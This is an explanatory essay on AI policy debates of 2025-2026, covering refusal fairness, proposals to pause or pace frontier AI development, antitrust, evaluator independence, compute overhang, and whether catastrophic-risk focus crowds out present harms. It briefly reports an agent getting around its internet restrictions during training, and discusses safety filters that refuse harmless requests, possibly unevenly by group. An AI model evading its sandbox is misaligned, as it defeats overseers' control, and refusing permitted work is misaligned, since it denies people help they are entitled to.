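This is good evidence that a filter can block much more harm with only a small rise in refusals of harmless requests. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because Anthropic ran the test itself and did not publish refusals by group. In a million harmless requests, a rise of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals. If all of those refusals went to a group that sent a tenth of the requests, that group's refusal rate would rise by 3.8 points.

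Covert dialect prejudice needs a different remedy, because a model can answer every question and still recommend worse jobs to some people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports some success with *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal calculations while it writes. Steering shifted the models' preference for standard English more than rewording the instructions or further training did. The study measured the models' preference between dialects when writing, so researchers would still have to test whether steering also makes the models' decisions about people fairer.

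Developers could check for most of these problems without collecting data on anyone's race, which would avoid the conflict between privacy and fairness described earlier. They could write the same harmless request in several dialects, or with different biographies, and publish how often the model refuses each version and how good its answers are.

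## Pausing or slowing frontier development

Some people want to slow or stop the development of more capable models to allow more time for safety work. Under a *pause*, companies stop a kind of work, such as training models above a certain size, for a set time. Under *pacing*, the term the laboratories prefer, companies keep training but take longer over each step so that their safeguards can keep up. Critics make three separate objections: a slowdown would let the leading companies limit competition, it would move the work to less careful developers, or it would only delay advances that would then arrive all at once.

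### From a six-month pause to five principles

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory agreed to stop. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have changed little there. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

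In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei still argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently by themselves or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the Hugging Face breach. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that laboratories in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China.

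Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Hassabis linked the essay to his own plan for an industry-wide standards body, and Musk reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay that turned the idea into five principles for a law. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The dispute over 10²⁵ operations is about where to draw that line. The table draws on Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

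| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training or internal use as well as before release; disclosure of serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders; power for regulators to block training, internal use or release | Works with METR and with British and American government testers |
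| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors | Has admitted some |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or release above set levels of capability without matching safeguards | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

Amodei describes Anthropic's own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He gives no figures for the capability levels and would have an expert agency set them.

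None of this would pause development. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do want a pause. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and halt advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

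### How much would the speed limit slow?

*Recursive self-improvement* means using AI to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. Full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part, does not exist yet, but Amodei thinks it may soon be possible. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

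Under the proposed speed limit, a company that has just trained a much better model must wait 60 to 90 days before using it to research more capable models. In the meantime, the company may use it for safety and security work. The delay gives people time to study the new model before it influences the next one.

The wait delays research by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model does research 20 per cent faster. During a 60-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in 50 days, so the company loses 10 days. If the new model were twice as fast, the company would lose 30.

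Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated waiting periods using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait after each new frontier model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, which has to assume how much AI speeds up research that nobody has yet done. But the effect is small because a company will always have its last model to work with, and that reason does not depend on the exact figures.

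The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Amodei's 14-day wait hardly counts as slowing down. Amodei would let the agency extend the wait, which would slow progress more, but a company could still work with its older models during that time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The 2026 halts are the first direct evidence about pausing at leading laboratories, though all were short and partial. Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describe the August pause at OpenAI. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the September one, which came after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. Anthropic announced its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* covers its November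 measures.

| When | What the company halted | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by trial and reward to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run of this kind, until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests; riskier training exercises, for several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September |
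| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models; the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | By the end of November it had a GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | The start of *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model, until at least January; general release of new frontier models | Small-scale research; sales of existing models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November |

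The race continued, and rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. These releases don't show that Anthropic's delay helped anyone, because both companies had presumably trained the models before Anthropic was due to start its own training run.

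The delay could hardly have moved market shares by early December either. A model that enters pretraining in November would normally reach customers months later, and Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. A fair test would compare Anthropic's share of spending before and after the date its next model would have come out, and allow for rivals' releases in between. The pause in releases may have an earlier effect if Anthropic has a better model ready, but by the end of November its newest public models were only three weeks old.

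Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before, so the delay did not obviously frighten investors. But the rise can't be attributed to the delay alone, because the essay also described how Anthropic was replacing other companies' software with its own, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell on that news.

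Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing in late October, and said the reason was to protect its model weights. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation, but it is somewhat more credible because a company can be sued for misleading investors.

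### Can rivals agree on a pace without forming a cartel?

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not allow AI companies "to basically form a safety cartel". Suppose two laboratories each spend $4 billion a year on new models, mainly to stop customers from switching to the other. If they agree to halve the pace, each saves $2 billion a year without losing customers, but the customers get better models later and are less likely to get a price cut.

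An agreement among AI companies to slow development could violate the Sherman Act, the US law that forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering their possible benefits. If a restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh its benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow down together looks like a limit on output, so it is legally much riskier than an agreement to do safety research together while each company chooses its own release dates. The law firm adds that an existing statute protecting joint research would cover pacing only in part.

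In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in an antitrust case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

Lawyers disagree about how the precedents apply to AI. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories limited their own options by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and competition, and that the law permits restrictions that support a legitimate joint effort.

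Companies that work together on safety can end up agreeing not to exceed a common standard. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. AI companies that agreed on four safety tests might likewise agree not to run a fifth.

In September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them over the alleged slowdown pact, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, which shows that they liked the idea, but their companies released more models within days.

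Sacks thinks the companies don't need an agreement. In a 13 September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, since between them they control the frontier. He added that they already have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and the companies could owe enormous damages after a serious cyberattack.

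Antitrust law does allow a company to slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November. But Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says self-regulation failed under competitive pressure at Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. The threat of damages is also a weak deterrent when a catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay.

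A waiting period required by law avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its rivals. In September Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or waive antitrust rules, but the five principles of November rely mainly on regulation. OpenAI's plan, which appeared hours after his second essay, relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role, according to Diario TI. This makes it easier to accuse the companies of forming a cartel.

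A law can still reduce competition. If Congress ordered the two laboratories in the example to halve their pace, each would save the same $2 billion. The public would benefit from the delay if the laboratories moved researchers to safety work. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. If the companies instead kept the savings as profit, von Thun's description would be fair.

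### Who do the evaluators answer to?

The evaluators are supposed to check whether companies use the time as promised, so their independence matters. The dispute is mostly about METR, the organisation Amodei named as an example. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that some of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Being paid by the company it evaluates is a more direct conflict of interest than anything alleged about METR.

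Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries more about ordinary careers. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for $80,000 will eventually apply for a job there, and may not want to upset a future employer. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, Karpf expects the money to come from the people who fund Anthropic. He compares this to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's false accounts.

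METR's November report gives some evidence for both sides. METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, although this was inconvenient for a company calling for restraint. But Diario TI notes that Anthropic withheld much of the underlying evidence for commercial reasons. thezvi, who supports embedded evaluators, also thinks the laboratories have not kept their promise to give them full employee-like access.

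Karpf's main point about the comparison is that real bank supervisors can demand documents because the law gives them that power. Amodei's November proposal would partly address this. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), it would make evaluators compulsory at every frontier company and allow them to come directly from the government. Government evaluators would not depend on Anthropic's donors or continued goodwill, though they could still leave for better-paid jobs there. Congress could bar them for, say, two years from joining a company they had examined.

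### Would the work move to less careful developers?

The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* presents the displacement objection as a story. Out of fear, the United States shuts its AI laboratories. Some of the researchers move to India and Australia, while China and other countries continue development. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as before, but the countries now building it care less about safety. The American safety research from those years is useless because researchers could not learn much from the weak models they used.

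A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the American lead, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag by seven months on average. A one-year pause in the United States alone would use up more than all of it. The lag may be shorter now. HotAir reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, though a single index can miss large differences in ability.

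Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's plan gives China some reason to think so, since he wants tighter chip controls alongside the slowdown. He needs those controls to answer the displacement objection, but they also make a joint agreement harder to reach.

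China's lack of enthusiasm does not show that its developers are less careful. The Chinese government warns about recursive self-improvement in its safety framework, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable systems. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, a modest start. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese laboratories somewhat, to the extent that they learn from American models and published methods, but nobody has measured this effect.

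The displacement objection also weakens the charge that the companies want a cartel. A pact to slow down is profitable only if customers have no better alternative, and many would leave if Chinese models kept improving. The companies would therefore gain only if the government also kept foreign models out of the American market. HotAir accuses Amodei of wanting that, which makes the restrictions on Chinese models discussed earlier an important part of any pacing law.

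### Would unused computing power cause a jump?

A pause on training does not have to stop companies from buying chips. Critics fear an *overhang*, in which unused computing power builds up during the pause and developers then use it all at once. Suppose today's largest training run uses one unit of compute, and the compute available for a company's largest run would normally grow fivefold a year, close to the four to five times that Epoch AI estimated in 2024.

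| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| One-year pause, chip buying continues | 1 | Up to 5, in a single jump | 25 |
| One-year pause, chip buying stops | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If companies keep buying chips during a one-year pause, they can train a model five times as large on the day it ends. By itself, this jump only returns them to the path they would have followed without the pause, because they own the same chips they would have owned anyway. If they stop buying chips, there is no jump, and they remain a year behind for as long as growth continues at the old rate. If they buy fewer and usable compute only doubles, they can train a model twice the pre-pause size when the pause ends and ten times the pre-pause size a year later.

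Companies would overshoot the pre-pause trend only if they did something extra, such as buying more chips than they otherwise would have because they feared a second ban. They could also fall short of the trend. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, and a strict pause stopped research on those methods too, developers with all their chips would still restart about five months behind.

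Even a jump back to the old path has a drawback. Without the pause, companies would have trained models of size 2, 3 and 4, and testers could have learned from each. After the pause, testers would face a model of size 5 without that experience. A regulator could prevent the jump by letting the largest run no more than double every three months. Companies would then need about 17 months to return to the old path. During the pause and those 17 months, models would be less powerful than they would have been without a pause. An overhang therefore makes a pause less useful and its end more abrupt, but does not cancel the time gained.

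The same arithmetic gives a very small overhang for Anthropic. If usable compute grows fivefold a year, six weeks of growth adds about 20 per cent.

There is little historical evidence. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had stalled and then jumped back to their earlier trend, and found no convincing example (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, 2023). That counts somewhat against the objection. But a war or a shortage of money that halts a technology usually halts production of its inputs too, whereas chip factories would keep running during a ban on training.

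### What the time is for, and who should set the terms

A slowdown is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Amodei says today's models can teach us a lot about how training goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay.

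Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that case-by-case approval would work even with more time, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warned that Amodei's proposal could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. If they are right, pacing could make weak accountability worse, since a company is harder to criticise once it has official approval. However, Amodei wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, so approval would not protect them in court.

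Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei would give officials the power to block a model but doesn't say who would restrain them. The Fable 5 order justifies that worry. Amodei does ask for a defined procedure, and its details would matter as much as the power itself.

Karpf thinks all three steps in the September essay are potentially good ideas and that Amodei believes what he writes. But he points out that every step benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise its promises when they get in its way. He wants elected governments to set the terms, and cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. On this view, which both sides of the argument tend to overlook, the slowdown should still go ahead, but the companies' motives are a reason not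 to let them write its rules.

Charlie Bullock has proposed a way to test Anthropic's sincerity. He considers the November essay very good, but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. He suggests that someone else write the strong bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

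## Putting catastrophic risk ahead of present harms

A pause or a speed limit is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. Some critics who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions think this priority does harm in itself, whatever rules come out of it. They argue that focusing on extinction takes limited attention and money away from present problems, such as software that is already rejecting job applicants.

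The AI Now Institute says fears of extinction "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" in policy debates and distracted governments from enforcing existing laws. Deepak P. worries that companies could use the label "safe AI" to sell products such as racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing, and software that sets gig workers' pay to maximise a platform's profit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the safety field has also given armies a looser idea of what "safe" means.

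Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call the first complaint the *distraction argument*. They find little evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, put technology executives in charge of the debate or shifted lawmakers' attention to the future. They argue, for example, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives had long dominated policy debates in other industries. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the group is not neutral.

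The distraction argument contains four claims that need different evidence. Talk of catastrophe might make the public care less about present harms, prevent new laws addressing them, divert research money from them, or change what government institutes work on.

### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about bias?

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

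One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the topics would differ but the style would not. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

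The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results at the 5 per cent level. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
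|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

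Only one of these results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it, though that study had no British participants and so can't rule out an effect in Britain. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

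This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that reading a frightening story about extinction makes people stop thinking about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read five items and answered questions about them in one sitting. A newspaper may also run a story about extinction in place of one about bias. Measuring the effect of that choice would require comparing readers of the two kinds of story with each other, instead of with people who read nothing.

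The experiments provide even less evidence about lawmakers and funders. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with time to hear only one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

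No direct replication seems to be public. The closest later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and found that lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more effectively than extinction did. The researchers had a practical interest in which message works, because their organisations campaign on AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found a similar order in news coverage from 27 countries, where existential risk came fifth of six categories, well behind harms to society and to legal rights.

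### What legislatures passed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the places that regulated frontier models also acted on present harms, which is evidence against the claim that concern about catastrophic risk crowds out other laws.

| Place | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025) | Suicide-prevention and other duties for companion chatbots (SB 243, 2025) |
| New York | RAISE Act (2025) | Rules for companion chatbots; notice to customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price (both 2025) |
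| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | A ban on AI therapy (2025); a ban on discriminatory AI in employment (passed in 2024, in force since January 2026) |
| US Congress | None | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025), against sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes |
| European Union | Duties for the largest general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, postponed in 2026 |

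But simply counting laws makes the record on present harms look better than it is. Most of the new American laws deal with a single product or abuse, and broad rules on discrimination and work have had less success. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss people.

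That sequence is weaker evidence of distraction than it looks. Newsom's reason for the veto was that the bill was too broad, and he had done nearly the opposite a year earlier. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 he signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. Different senators also wrote SB 53, SB 243 and SB 7, so the bills did not compete for one sponsor's time.

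Colorado's experience shows that opposition from employers, technology companies and the White House can hold back a discrimination law even when no catastrophic-risk law competes with it. The state passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024. In August 2025, under pressure from business, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. President Trump then singled it out in a December 2025 order against state AI rules, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers.

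The critics' strongest example comes from the European Union. Its duties for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring software, were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European job applicants will therefore wait 16 months longer for protection. The EU did not delay the systemic-risk duties for large models, which are meant to prevent catastrophes and are already in force.

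But the order in which the rules arrived does not show why the EU delayed some of them. The European Commission said companies needed technical standards that were not ready. The AI Now Institute, writing in 2025 about Europe's earlier retreat from regulation, blamed right-wing electoral gains, pressure from Trump and the growing treatment of AI as a security matter. Of these, only the treatment of AI as a security matter has much to do with the safety agenda. The EU law that delayed the rules also added a ban on AI-generated intimate images.

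Deepak P. finds an earlier influence on the EU's AI Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" meant the safety of people and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, a press release promised that AI itself would be safe, which he reads as a sign that hidden harms to people had lost priority. This evidence is weak because he compares a legal text with a press release, which also promised respect for fundamental rights. The final Act also kept the draft's rules on hiring.

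### Who gets the research money

Funding for work on catastrophic risk has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose totals add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

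These totals are rough. Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. The 2026 sum includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's programme also covers AI's effects on young people, and by November it had not published a list of its AI grants.

Figures for research on present harms are less reliable. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), written for a company that helps people find grants, reports $500 million from ten foundations and $18 million from the US National Science Foundation. The foundations plan to spend their money over five years, or about $100 million a year, through a project called Humanity AI. On these numbers, catastrophic risk gets more than 15 times as much as present harms. The true ratio is probably lower, because the figure for present harms leaves out the foundations' other grants,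 most university budgets and public money outside the United States. The categories also overlap. Almeida counts a $40 million Open Philanthropy programme for technical safety research as ethics funding.

A large funding gap between the two fields doesn't show that money was diverted from one to the other. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also fund work on malaria and about ten other causes, so a dollar they withdrew from AI safety might go to mosquito nets rather than to a study of hiring software. Funding for work on present harms also kept growing after the risk of extinction from AI became a public issue in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021.

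The clearest loss of research money came in April 2025, when the National Science Foundation announced that it would end grants that no longer matched its priorities, including work on misinformation and on diversity. The decision came from an administration with little sympathy for either side of this dispute, not from concern about catastrophic risk.

Competition for researchers is a more plausible form of distraction than competition for grants. Suppose a university trains ten people a year who can test language models well. If safety organisations offer three times the salary and hire eight of them, research on discrimination loses people even though no foundation has cut funding for it. Nobody seems to have counted such moves, but a researcher could by tracking the later jobs of people who published on fairness before 2023.

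### What the two safety institutes dropped

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse.

It is unclear how much Britain gave up. The institute's founding paper of 2023 warned that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but Deepak P. found hardly any practical plans for dealing with such problems in the safety initiatives. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said when it was renamed that security had been its focus from the start. The institute didn't abandon social questions altogether, since its researchers later ran large experiments on how chatbots change people's political opinions.

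The American change went further. In March 2025 Wired reported, in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models*, that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness. Partners had previously been asked to help find and fix models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth, but were now asked to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and was also told to assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

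A change of government explains the American case much better than the safety agenda does. The same instructions removed "safety" and "fairness" together. Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI, which dealt with both catastrophic risks and discrimination. Three days before the British renaming, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a position that people who wanted to put catastrophic risk first would be unlikely to take.

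The safety agenda may still have made the cuts easier. It had led governments to treat weapons and hacking as the serious dangers, and at the 2023 summit in Britain, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic risks. A minister who wanted to drop the work on bias could keep the rest and say that the institute was still doing its main job. If safety advocates had insisted from the beginning that discrimination was a safety failure, dropping that work would have been more awkward, though probably not impossible.

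### Weaker standards in defence

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, make a different argument about the word "safety". They explain that in engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed in effect that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technologists should measure the risk and democratic institutions should set the limit.

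Engineers express such limits as *safety integrity levels*, which state how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. At level 1, the least demanding, it may fail up to 10 per cent of the time, and at level 4 up to 0.01 per cent. If an army calls on a system 10,000 times, it may fail up to 1,000 times at level 1 and at most once at level 4.

Engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence, to show that one system in one setting meets its required safety level. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the term without limiting it to a specific system and setting. They criticise, for example, the claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which comes with no number and no definition of catastrophe. They also object to general tests of ability, because a high score on puzzles does not show how often a model will misread an intercepted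 message in a war. They call replacing established safety methods with such claims and tests "safety revisionism", and say that fear of China and of extinction has helped to justify it.

The critics' argument about vocabulary is persuasive, because a procurement officer who reads "safety case" could reasonably assume that someone has set a limit and met it. But their evidence comes from documents and earlier reporting, and they don't identify a military system that officials approved because an AI company's safety framework misled them. Their most serious example is the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza, including models that transcribed and translated Arabic poorly. It shows the danger of using badly tested systems in war, but not that the AI safety field caused their use.

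Rivalry with China could by itself explain fast military adoption. Vance, who wanted AI built quickly, dismissed safety rather than redefining it. Anthropic, whose warnings about catastrophe are among the loudest, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons. Investigators with access to defence records could test the argument by checking whether officials accepted AI companies' safety documents in place of the failure limits they would demand of other equipment.

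### Can the same rules serve both?

Safety advocates often reply that the two agendas help each other, a view stated in the title of *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could leave societies less able to handle other catastrophic threats. If so, a government that reduced present harms would also reduce future ones. Swoboda and colleagues agree that the agendas need not compete, but concede some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning racist text out of training data may do nothing to stop a model from escaping control.

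Audits and incident reports could address both catastrophic risk and present harms, but the frontier laws don't yet use them that way. SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, and a hiring model that wrongly rejected 100,000 women would not count as one. The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer kept its promises about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could widen both duties, but an auditor who understands biological weapons may know little about employment law, so wider audits would require paying for two kinds of expertise.

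Liability adapts more easily because the injured person brings the complaint, so the law doesn't have to list every harm in advance. The same rule can cover a rejected job applicant and a hospital shut down by hackers. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, which was a loss for people worried about either kind of harm.

According to the AI Now Institute, the spring 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defense against lawsuits. A safety measure like that would directly obstruct lawsuits by people the product had already harmed.
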